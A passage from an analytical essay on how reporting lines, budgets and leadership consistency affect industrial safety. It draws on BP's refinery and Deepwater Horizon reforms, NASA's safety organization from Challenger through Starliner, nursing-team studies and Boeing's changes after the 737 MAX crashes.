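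BP had a chance to learn much of this earlier, after three incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. The British safety regulator found that decentralized management had hindered a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. Three BP process safety engineers later wrote that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking."

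### BP's safety division after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. BP's exploration business had much the same structure as its refineries. According to Hopkins's analysis of the accident, which Monteiro and colleagues summarize, engineers reported to the line managers of largely independent regional businesses. If an engineer proposed a safer but more expensive method, the manager could reject it because of its cost before any senior engineer saw it. Experts at headquarters wrote guidance but did not check how the regional businesses applied it.

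BP then created a central division called Safety & Operational Risk. The division placed its own specialists inside the operating units, where they had "defined intervention rights" over technical and operational activities. The specialists answered to the division instead of the local manager, and the division reported to the top of the company. BP also created a post it had not had before Texas City, for a safety expert who reported directly to the chief executive.

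Basing a safety specialist at the site with the right to intervene goes well beyond direct access to top management. The specialist can affect the work on the spot, without depending on someone at headquarters to act. Being there also gives the specialist a better chance of noticing a problem that no operator has reported.

BP's reform is good evidence of what a company can set up after a disaster, but very weak evidence that this structure works. Monteiro and colleagues regard the structure as a better model than the one they studied, but they give no figures on how often the specialists intervened, how often BP's managers overruled them or whether major accidents became rarer. A simple comparison of BP before and after 2010 would not show what the division achieved, partly because BP sold the Texas City refinery in 2013, which would have changed its accident record under any structure.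 The later deaths at its Toledo refinery, where workers did not use their authority to stop the unit, show that serious accidents remained possible, but not whether the division made them less likely.

### Does structure create culture?

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Hopkins argues that culture comes from the way a company is organized, which is why he doubts culture campaigns. He says decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety, while central control of risk encourages good habits. The book draws on cases from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force.

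The argument starts with who rewards the safety manager. Suppose a safety manager reports to both the head of the business unit and a corporate head of safety. In this matrix structure, the two bosses formally share authority. Monteiro and colleagues observe that in practice one of them usually chooses the person for the job, sets the goals and judges the results. The safety manager comes to care about that boss's approval as well as the bonus, and the other reporting line becomes secondary, or "dotted".

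If the stronger boss also has production targets, the safety manager has a reason to avoid concluding that a risk is intolerable. It is more comfortable to call the risk moderate and accept it for a few weeks. When nothing goes wrong, the practice becomes normal. An outsider might then diagnose a poor safety culture and recommend training, but the safety manager would still have the same boss and the same reasons to give way.

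Hopkins also suggests looking at what a company centralizes to find out what matters to it. In one of his examples, which Brady repeats, McDonald's controls quality centrally because it wants customers to have the same experience everywhere. At BP, headquarters kept close control of cost targets and left process safety to the refineries.

*Culture follows structure* (Ted Baker, 2026) extends the argument beyond heavy industry to England's National Health Service. Baker, who chairs the country's health safety investigation body, writes that inquiries have called for cultural change for thirty years and that the same failures have returned. In Baker's view, staff who keep quiet are adapting rationally to their workplace. Of the hundreds of organizations Baker visited as a hospital inspector, those with the strongest safety cultures had clear accountability and leaders who asked hard questions.

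Baker's list of structural features also includes staff who "genuinely believed that raising a concern would make a difference," which most people would call culture. If structure includes everything that affects how people behave at work, the claim that structure comes first is almost true by definition. Hopkins's version is easier to test because it concerns reporting lines and control over decisions.

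There are reasons to doubt that version too. Executives who already care about safety are more likely to give it a strong central department, so culture may shape structure as well as result from it. Most of the evidence comes from companies that had disasters, and Amoco doesn't fit well because it neglected the refinery under a centralized safety organization. Some surveys even found fewer injuries at decentralized firms.

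### Three incidents at one oil company

In 2016 and 2017, Monteiro and colleagues observed meetings, interviewed staff and read documents in the exploration and production business of one unnamed oil and gas company. Each regional operating unit had its own safety manager, who reported to the unit's general manager and had only a secondary, or "dotted," reporting line to headquarters. The corporate head of health, safety and environment likewise had a dotted line to the chief executive. The corporate safety department had one expert doing technical work on major hazards, and that person had "an impossible workload."

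The company had also recently reorganized its human resources department so that each unit's HR manager answered to a more senior HR manager, in a solid reporting line up to headquarters. By Hopkins's test, the company cared more about managing personnel consistently than about managing explosion risks consistently.

The first incident involved backup pumps at two production facilities in different units. At facility A, either of two pumps could supply a safety system on its own. Facility B had three pumps and needed two. Both facilities took one pump out of service for repair, which left them without a spare. Staff at A decided this changed the risk, analyzed it and paid for a temporary external supply. At B, staff filled in the forms, concluded that nothing had changed because two pumps still worked, and kept operating for almost two months. The regulator inspected both facilities and shut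 B down until its operators repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

Monteiro and colleagues did not calculate the risk at each facility. If every pump had a 5% chance of failing when needed, losing the spare would raise the chance of system failure from 0.25% to 5% at A, and from 0.7% to 9.8% at B. On these assumptions, B, which took no precautions, had the greater risk.

The second incident severely injured two operators. The company's engineers had revised a standard for work on onshore oil wells to require crews always to separate gas from the oil and burn it in a flare. One regional unit had too few flares under its contract. Instead of ordering more, its staff carried out a basic hazard analysis and asked for a waiver, which the unit's own manager could approve. Under the waiver, the crew would release the gas into the air and check its concentration with portable detectors. Nobody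 consulted the experts who had written the standard. The unit approved three similar waivers in two months. On the day of the accident, nobody monitored the gas, and a cloud of it caught fire two hours after work began.

The third case ended well. To save time during maintenance shutdowns, crews had begun replacing the bolts on pipe joints one at a time while the pipes were still under pressure. Two senior managers, who worried about what they were not hearing, had asked the corporate safety staff to look for dangerous maintenance practices. A corporate expert found that the company's procedure for the bolts left out important requirements of the industry standard and recommended stopping the practice immediately. Stopping would delay maintenance already under way, so the expert took the matter to the head of production and then to the director of the whole business. Both agreed to stop despite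 the cost.

Monteiro and colleagues conclude from the third case that good leaders are not enough, since the practice would have continued if the two managers had not asked. The case is also their clearest example of what direct access can do. The expert had direct access to two managers who could stop the work, but only because they had granted it for one study. A permanent right of access would have let the next expert reach top management even if the managers were less curious.

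The company's structure also let operating staff choose between safety reviews when a plan should have had to pass both. When they disliked the advice of the business area's process safety specialists, they sometimes asked the corporate expert for a second opinion and used whichever suited them. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe plan, the chance that at least one approves it is 36%. The experts began to meet informally so that they would give the same answer.

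These cases show how a decentralized structure can lead to bad decisions, but not how often. Monteiro and two colleagues, including Hopkins, chose incidents that illustrated their argument and had no centralized company for comparison. Facility A made a careful decision even though it had the same structure as facility B. The researchers accept that decentralized companies can be safe, and argue only that a careless decision is more likely somewhere in the company at some point. A small chance in each unit adds up across a large company. If each of ten units had a 5% chance per year of approving a waiver like the one for the flare, the chance of at least one such approval in a given year would be 40%.

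### The design they recommend

In the second part of their study, Monteiro and colleagues (2020) propose a structure similar to BP's after 2010. In their proposal, specialists in major hazards work at the operating units so that they can spot problems early and stay in touch with daily work. They answer to more senior specialists in a separate reporting line that runs to the top of the company. Each unit's manager still receives their advice but no longer controls their careers.

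At the company in the study, direct access to top management would have affected each incident differently. At facility B, a specialist who reported to corporate management would probably have recognized the missing pump as a change in risk. For the flare waiver, the specialist would also have needed authority over the decision, because the same manager would still have made it if the specialist could only object. For the bolts, the new reporting line would have given safety staff at the units a regular way to raise the problem, though somebody would still have had to notice it.

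Centralization also has drawbacks. Executives who have to decide more questions can become overloaded and respond slowly. Keeping specialists at the units limits this problem, because they can settle most matters without calling headquarters if they have enough authority. The design also relies heavily on the senior specialists. If they share a mistaken belief, they can spread it to every unit, whereas facilities A and B at least made different decisions that the regulator could compare.

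Monteiro and colleagues note that companies resist this kind of change and tend to make it only after a major accident, as BP and TEPCO did. This timing makes the effect of the change hard to measure. A company that has just had a disaster usually faces stricter regulators and has new reasons to spend on maintenance, so any improvement in its safety record may have little to do with the new reporting lines.

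## Who should control the safety budget?

A safety team with direct access to the chief executive still needs money to pay inspectors. NASA is the best-documented example of an organization whose safety staff got their money from the managers they checked. Between 1986 and 2003, five inquiries concluded that the agency's safety staff lacked independence, and the staff's funding was a large part of the problem.

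### Safety staff on the program's money

In the early 1960s NASA briefly had an office for reliability and quality. The human spaceflight program paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organization charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reviews NASA's safety, and made NASA set up separate safety offices at headquarters, in its programs and at the field centers that run human spaceflight. Funding for these offices remained tied to the programs they oversaw.

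On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. In a teleconference with NASA managers the evening before, engineers from the booster manufacturer had argued against launching. Nobody had invited a safety representative. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program." Budget cuts had left the safety staff without enough people, independence or authority.

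The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator, NASA's chief. The head would also have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, and enough staff to do it. NASA created the office in July 1986. Its head reported to the administrator but lacked the recommended authority, and most safety staff elsewhere in NASA still depended on programs and field centers for money.

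In 1990 auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors also worried that safety managers had too little flexibility. If the shuttle program paid for a safety engineer's hours, for example, the engineer's manager could not easily move those hours to a new problem that the program did not want to study. Most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent, but NASA did not introduce it.

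NASA's safety staff lost more influence in the 1990s, when the agency was trying to cut the cost of flying the shuttle. In 1996 it began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over day-to-day "oversight" of safety, and NASA kept "insight," which meant following the work through reviews and statistics. NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its own safety expertise. The advisory panel reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable new risk.

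Three years later, after several close calls, NASA asked another team to look at the shuttle. The team found that the safety organization was not independent enough and that managers were using past success to justify accepting more risk, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that NASA still had no independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed creating one and giving it one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

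### What the Columbia board found

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. During the ascent, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing in orbit, but the program's managers did not obtain them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

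NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The board had also expected to find safety staff closely involved in launch reviews and in the meetings that managed the flight, but it found them largely silent. The safety organization relied on the shuttle program for its resources and could do little detailed analysis of its own. Its staff could either accept the program's engineering or argue against it in meetings where the other side nearly always had more information.

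Dependence on the program's money explains only some of the failures. The board also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analyzing them, even when they had the tools to do so. The engineers who assessed the foam strike had the right expertise and good leadership, but they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission, and a larger safety budget would not have changed that.

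One of the board's two recommendations on both structure and money was to create an independent technical authority, an engineering body that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this body could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. Without such a body, the managers who had to launch on time could also relax requirements that could delay a launch.

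The second recommendation was to give NASA's headquarters safety office its own resources and direct line authority over all the shuttle program's safety staff. This would have completed the reform that the Rogers Commission had asked for 17 years earlier. The safety researcher David Woods also argued after the accident for giving NASA's safety organization independent funding. The board asked NASA for a detailed plan but did not require it to finish either recommended change before flying again.

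### A simulation of the new authority

NASA set up the Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders made its decisions, with help from "trusted agents" who worked on the projects. NASA then asked researchers at MIT how it could tell whether the arrangement was working. In response, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated the arrangement in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. System dynamics calculates how quantities such as launch rate, staffing and risk affect one another from month to month.

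The researchers started with a small model of the events behind the Columbia accident. In one feedback loop, successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. In another, fixing problems made people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Budget cuts reduced that effort further. Because accidents usually took years to occur, each cut seemed harmless and encouraged the next. Risk in the model rose unnoticed, fell after an accident focused attention on safety, and then rose again. The researchers concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when a program looks most successful, which is also when a request for more safety money is hardest to justify.

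The full model had nine linked parts, including the aging of the shuttles, the allocation of safety resources and the skills of safety staff. One test simulated NASA contracting out a larger share of its work. Risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors properly, then climbed steeply. If real programs behave this way, the advisory panel could have been right to find no problem in 1996 even though NASA was approaching the point where risk would climb.

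In an early test of the technical authority, the researchers assumed that it would improve reporting and safety reviews and give safety staff more power. Risk fell, but those assumptions guaranteed that result. The researchers then added the authority itself to the model, with influence that could rise or fall.

Dulac and colleagues also made a hazard analysis of the authority, much as engineers would for a machine. They identified four ways for it to fail:

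- It might approve something unsafe.
- It might block something safe, which would hold up NASA's work and cost the authority support.
- It might take so long to decide that its decisions had little effect, which would also cost it support.
- It might make good decisions that did not change how NASA built and flew its spacecraft.

The researchers considered these failures for each part of NASA involved in safety decisions and listed 250 risks. About three-quarters of the risks corresponded to something in the simulation, which helped the researchers decide which to measure.

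The simulation ran 200 times, with the settings for the authority varied randomly by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Even then, its influence slowly declined because people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. In one successful run, the next serious accident or incident came around month 850, about 71 years after the start.

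In the remaining runs of the model, the authority gained influence at first and then collapsed because it had too few staff, too little money or too little support. Accidents followed, and NASA put more resources into safety analysis, but the authority's overloaded staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying. The study's most useful result for budgets is that the extra money did not help, because the authority had already lost too much credibility.

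The researchers looked for early signs of such a collapse. Waivers were a poor sign, because they piled up only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rose sooner. If the authority's staff can investigate 20 problems a month and 24 arrive, they fall behind by 48 problems in a year. In the model, overloaded staff cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more problems came back. Another early sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

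The study also found a gap in the protected budget, which the managers under review could not cut. The warrant holders had their own management chain and funding, but the trusted agents who supplied much of their information did not. These agents still worked on the projects and felt the same cost and schedule pressure as everyone else.

The 75% figure depends on the starting values the researchers chose and the 30% range around them, so it does not forecast the real authority's chance of success. The simulations also ran for 1,000 months, or 83 years, while the real shuttles flew for 30. The method is better suited to finding weak points, such as the trusted agents' position, which NASA could have confirmed by checking its own payroll. The technical authority program being studied paid part of the study's cost.

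### What became of the reform

Later in the 2000s, NASA dropped the warrant holders and spread technical authority among engineers, safety officers and medical officers. Its rules still keep funding for these roles separate from program budgets. But much of the authority runs through the field centers, which are closer to the programs than headquarters is. If most of a center's engineers work on one large program, its director has a reason to want that program to continue.

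In 2024 the National Academies' *Continued Success at NASA at Risk Due to Budget and Program Mismatch* recommended that NASA review whether its technical oversight of programs still had working checks and balances. In 2025 President Trump proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24%, from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion, and its workforce from 17,391 to 11,853. NASA's leaders discussed a new structure with employees at an internal meeting on June 25, according to *NASA Looking at Organizational Change Amid Workforce and Budget Cutbacks* (2025).

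Current and former employees objected that July in a letter reproduced in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*. They wrote that leaders had suggested at the June meeting that technical authority would change, and argued that any change should be made for safety and not in "anticipation of future budget cuts." They used NASA's procedure for formal dissent, which entitles an employee to a timely decision from a higher level of management, and addressed the letter to the acting administrator because the chain of technical authority ends there. Scientific American (2025) reported that 156 of the 287 people who had signed when the letter came out did so anonymously. A right of direct access is less useful if more than half of the people using it are afraid to give their names.

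NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center lost 48% of its safety and mission assurance staff in 2025, while about 40% of all employees at its main campus in Maryland left. *National Academies: NASA Goddard Needs A Vision, Trust Restored* (Smith, 2026) reports these figures from a National Academies inquiry published on December 4, 2026. NASA's press secretary said that any reductions would "protect safety-critical roles" (Chang, 2025, *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*), but that did not happen at Goddard. The inquiry also found that staff feared reprisals for raising bad news, though it found no evidence of any. Goddard lost safety staff even though Congress had kept NASA's science budget, which pays for most of the center's work, largely intact.

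In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, was now also its chief engineer. Kshatriya is NASA's chief operating officer, and the directors of its ten field centers report directly to him, according to NASA's *Amit Kshatriya*. An engineer who takes an objection to the chief engineer is therefore taking it to someone who also helps run the agency. NASA described the change as a way to ensure autonomy in critical engineering decisions. This claim has some merit, because the directorates that run the missions now report to the administrator, not to the chief engineer. But the Columbia board wanted the technical authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and a chief operating officer can hardly avoid that responsibility. The safety office still has a separate head. When NASA appointed a new one in August, Kshatriya signed the announcement,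 according to NASA Watch's *Nathan Vassberg* (2026).

### Starliner

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in 2024. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station and wanted two working suppliers. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk and launched two astronauts in June. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could not move forward for a time. The crew recovered four of them and docked.

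Managers and engineers then argued for weeks over whether the astronauts should come home in the Starliner capsule. Investigators later interviewed 66 people about the mission. Some felt that NASA's engineers had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Others saw managers' optimistic presentation of data as lobbying. The program had also long been under schedule pressure. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, it was within six months of a planned launch, which left little room to start tests that might take longer.

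NASA eventually brought the Starliner capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX vehicle in March 2025. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. If its one remaining backup had also failed, a crew on board would have died. The people who objected therefore got the right result, even though one participant called the meetings the ugliest they had been in.

In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and admitted that its wish for two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. According to the investigators, the root causes were Boeing's poor systems engineering, the program's desire for two successful suppliers, and NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which meant that NASA knew too little about the capsule. None of these concerned who paid for safety staff. The investigators called NASA's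 approach "limited touch," according to Aerospace America, and it resembles the "insight" that NASA settled for in 1996. A safety office with its own budget can still lack the knowledge to challenge a contractor if nobody buys access to the contractor's data.

If NASA had declared the Starliner incident a mishap soon after docking, its safety office would have taken over responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA waited about 20 months to make that declaration. The NASA advisory panel's 2025 report recommended timely declarations and listed technical authority, workforce and budgets among the connected causes of the agency's biggest challenges.

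### Four budget rules

Suppose a program spends $200 million a year, including $10 million on 50 safety staff. Its budget then falls by 20%, to $160 million. The effect on the safety staff depends on the rule that sets their budget.

| Rule | Safety money after the cut | What it protects | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program buys the safety work it wants | Any amount, for example $5 million | Nothing | None needed |
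| Safety gets a fixed 5% of the program's budget | $8 million | Safety's share | Relabel other costs as safety |
| Headquarters sets and pays the sum | $10 million, unless headquarters lowers it | The amount, against the program's managers | Give the safety staff extra work |
| The board approves a minimum, here $9 million | At least $9 million | A lower limit, against all managers | Leave posts vacant |

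The first rule is close to what NASA's field centers had in 1990. One advantage is that the program's managers know their hardware. Another is that they are less likely to order an unnecessary analysis if they pay for it themselves. A manager who believes in the safety work could leave its budget alone and cut everything else. But halving the safety budget would save only $5 million of the $40 million that the program must save, and the program would lose 25 safety staff.

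Giving safety a fixed share of the program's budget is easy to understand and spreads cuts evenly. It makes sense if safety work shrinks with the program, for instance because there are fewer launches, but often the work doesn't shrink. A program that flies less still has the same fuel tank to inspect, and one that has lost a fifth of its engineers may need more checking. The rule also gives safety the most money when the program is growing and the least when money is short, which is when the earlier studies of debt and injuries suggest that people get hurt.

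If headquarters keeps the safety budget at $10 million, the program has $150 million left for everything else, instead of the $152 million it would have had under a fixed share. Safety staff are such a small part of the program's costs that fully protecting their budget takes only about 1% of what the program spent on other activities before the cut. This is the Columbia board's approach, and it stops the program's managers from punishing an unwelcome finding. It does not protect the staff from cuts by headquarters, and a 25% cut like BP's in 1999 would leave a centrally funded safety office with $7.5 million.

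A minimum approved by the board covers that case. Managers can spend more than $9 million, but to spend less they have to ask the directors, who then share responsibility for the decision. NASA has no corporate board, so Congress would have to approve its minimum. Regulators and courts can also impose a minimum, as when a legal settlement requires a company to spend a set sum on safety. However, the minimum easily becomes the normal budget, and it loses value unless someone adjusts it for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $9 million in ten years would buy only what $6.7 million buys today.

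### Getting around the rules

A program can get around a fixed share by relabeling other work as safety. If it already spends $3 million a year on routine maintenance planning and starts to call this safety work, the accounts still show $8 million for safety, but only $5 million pays for people who do safety checks. That is the same amount as when the manager halved the budget in the earlier example. A program can also shrink the total from which the share is calculated. If it moves $40 million of its remaining spending into a separate upgrade project, 5% of the other $120 million is only $6 million.

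When headquarters sets the safety office's budget, the program never handles the money, so it has a harder time relabeling it. But the program can drop $3 million worth of its own tests and expect the safety office to do them, leaving only $7 million of the office's $10 million for its original work. The program can also be slow to share data or lend the office engineers. An office with protected funding may still rely heavily on people whose time someone else controls, as NASA's trusted agents show.

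Any of these rules, including the board's minimum, can fail if posts stay vacant. A budget of $9 million pays for 45 people. If managers freeze hiring and 15 posts stay empty, the company spends only $6 million, even though the approved budget has not changed. This can happen without anyone intending it. Goddard's safety office lost nearly half its people during a government-wide reduction in staff, and there is no sign that anyone there set out to empty the office.

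Most of these evasions are easier to prevent than to detect. A company can let its internal auditors, who do not answer to the program, decide what counts as safety spending. It can forbid managers to spend money from vacant safety posts on other things without the board's consent. It can report the number of filled posts and completed inspections to the board along with the budget, because a board that sees only the $9 million will not know that a third of the posts are vacant.

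Protecting a safety budget does not determine how large it should be. A budget that nobody can cut may preserve work that is no longer useful, and a program that gets free analyses from headquarters has little reason to limit its requests. An organization can reduce this problem by funding the work of making something safe separately from the work of checking it. The program would pay for a stronger wing panel from its own budget, since it can best compare that with other designs. Headquarters would pay the engineer who decides whether the panel meets the requirement, and the board would set the minimum spending on such engineers. A program manager who wanted fewer objections would then have to persuade headquarters to spend less, and headquarters would have to persuade the board to go below the minimum.

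## What happens when safety messages and spending disagree?

Employees can usually tell how much safety matters to their leaders from what those leaders fund, reward and delay, and they adjust their own work to match. If a chief executive says that safety comes first but provides no money or time for it, employees learn to discount the message. They may also discount later safety messages, even from a leader who means them.

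### Learning from what leaders do

The psychologist Edgar Schein held that leaders create an organization's culture through what they systematically notice, measure, control and reward. *The use and abuse of culture* (Hopkins, 2018) illustrates this with railways, where trains are supposed to arrive within three minutes of schedule. At one railway in New South Wales, top managers received punctuality figures twice a day. Supervisors questioned late drivers, and in extreme cases the company fined or suspended them, so drivers knew that punctuality mattered without needing a slogan. After a crash at Glenbrook, investigators named this commitment to punctuality as one of the causes, because the driver had been speeding to make up time.

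The psychologist Dov Zohar studied safety climate, employees' shared beliefs about how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. Most managers favor safety when it requires no sacrifice, so employees learn more from watching what managers do when it would delay the work. *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, by Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues, describes Zohar's point that words and actions need not match. A supervisor may preach safety but drop it when the team falls behind, or work safely without ever mentioning it.

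Slogans carry little information about managers' priorities when almost every manager uses them. Suppose a new employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the plant manager would put safety before output. If all managers who would do this say "safety first," but 90% of the others say it too, hearing the slogan raises the employee's estimate only to 53%.

Suppose an inspector then asks for a shutdown, and 60% of managers who put safety first would agree, compared with 10% of the others. If the manager agrees, the employee's estimate of the probability that the manager puts safety first rises to 87%. If the manager refuses, it falls to 33%. The decision is more informative than a slogan because a shutdown is expensive.

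If only 30% of uncommitted managers used the slogan, hearing it would raise the estimated chance that a manager is committed from 50% to 77%. Managers who use the slogan without meaning it therefore make it less useful to managers who mean it.

A few months before the Texas City explosion, BP held workshops to teach people to notice early signs of danger. According to Hopkins, they became good at it and began to report what they saw. But BP had provided no extra resources for dealing with the reports, so nothing happened, and people quickly became disillusioned.

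Hopkins also describes a company that backed its safety message with action. Shell was having a large vessel built in a Korean shipyard and was worried about the high death rate in the country's yards, so its contract required the immediate dismissal of the senior manager of any area where someone died. The first time someone died, the manager lost the job, and Hopkins reports that behavior in the yard changed at once. This is a single anecdote without accident figures, but it fits the idea that people respond quickly to consequences they can see.

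### Studies of nurses and their supervisors

Researchers call the match between a leader's words and actions "behavioral integrity." Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) surveyed 54 nursing teams for *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*. Each team had a head nurse and at least three nurses who reported to them, according to Infection Control Today. The researchers looked at treatment errors six months later.

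Teams whose head nurse acted on stated safety values gave safety a higher priority. Their members also had more psychological safety, meaning they felt safer admitting mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors to the head nurse, while teams with more psychological safety reported more.

Reported errors are therefore an ambiguous measure of safety. A team that makes ten errors and reports half of them has fewer on record than a team that makes six and reports them all, although the second team's patients are safer. Leroy and colleagues found that the link between safety priority and fewer reported errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety, as one would expect if those teams' records were more accurate.

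Halbesleben and colleagues tried to measure injuries separately from the reporting of injuries. They surveyed nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart, and matched all three surveys for 658 nurses, 61% of those employed there. The nurses rated statements, including one about whether their head nurse delivered the promised consequences on safety matters. They also recorded their own injuries (such as needlesticks), the workdays they had missed, and whether they had told the hospital about the injuries. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 injuries in each six-month period.

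| Link with the first rating of the head nurse | Same survey | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Severity of injuries | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Share of injuries reported | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

These are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between nurses that the rating statistically accounts for. For the number of injuries, that share is 14% after six months and 4% after a year, so the rating is a modest predictor. Nurses who rated their head nurse higher were later less likely to work around safety procedures and more willing to speak up, and both predicted fewer injuries.

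The order of events supports a causal explanation. A model in which injuries later lowered nurses' opinion of their head nurse fitted the data poorly. But the same nurses supplied the ratings and the injury counts, and confidentiality rules kept the researchers from knowing which unit each nurse worked in. A badly understaffed ward might have both many injuries and a head nurse whose promises looked empty. Only two of about 50 head nurses left during the study, so it could not show what happens when a more consistent leader takes over.

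The nurses judged their immediate boss, who may have had little control over the hospital's budget. Halbesleben and colleagues note that some leaders must promote high safety values they cannot act on. The study supports the claim that consistency matters, but it did not measure spending. Consistency is also not enough by itself, because a manager can be consistent by openly disregarding safety.

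There is more research on safety climate in general. Halbesleben and colleagues call safety climate a robust leading indicator of safety outcomes, citing a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues. But a review that Hopkins quotes found little evidence of a relationship between safety culture and safety performance. Both conclusions could be right, because safety culture has no agreed definition, while safety climate concerns a narrower question that researchers can ask in a survey.

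### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots needed. In January 2021, the company agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. In return, the Justice Department deferred prosecution.

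Boeing had made safety commitments before. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a company. In a 2015 settlement it pledged to introduce one anyway. The FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020, after both crashes. By then Boeing had begun to create new safety posts and committees:

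| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also opened Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal. |
| 2020 | The board gave itself the right to take back bonuses from executives whose negligence compromises safety. |
| 2021 | Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer. |
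| 2022 | Boeing appointed a neutral adviser for employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. |

Congress ordered an outside review of the results. A panel of experts chosen by the FAA held more than 250 interviews, examined seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel finished in February 2024, weeks after a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Its findings, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describe a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Employees consistently described the changes after the crashes as the start of Boeing's "safety journey." But many did not know what the company's safety programs were for, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted the programs would last.

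The panel asked Boeing for evidence that it put safety above all other priorities. The documents, surveys and interviews did not match the commitment Boeing described. Boeing counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also asked for data on whether Boeing's measures to protect its certification staff were working, and Boeing provided none.

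More than 1,000 Boeing employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf, such as inspecting aircraft and approving designs. Boeing had moved them into a separate organization, and the panel found that this reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. In practice, some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little contact with their new ones.

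Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their own managers about safety problems. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these reports. A manager who decided on pay and promotion could also investigate a report from within their own chain of command.

In 2022 product safety determined about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award, or some $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. Boeing's safety policy at the time included the statement "we make safety our top priority." In August 2023 the company changed this to "safety is our foundation." The new wording may be more accurate, since Hopkins argues that most companies cannot make safety their overriding priority and stay in business. But a law passed after the crashes required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is their highest priority. Any company that complies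 will be telling its employees something that its budget probably contradicts.

The FAA panel's evidence was mostly qualitative. The panel did not report what share of employees held each view, and it had no other manufacturer to compare with Boeing. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. But the unions' surveys also suggested that many employees knew little about the safety programs. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

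### A known risk on the assembly line

Safety and schedule conflicted most clearly at Boeing over the order of work in its factories. Employees are supposed to assemble each aircraft in a fixed sequence. If they miss a step and the plane moves on, someone has to do it later, when the work area is harder to reach and they may have to remove installed parts.

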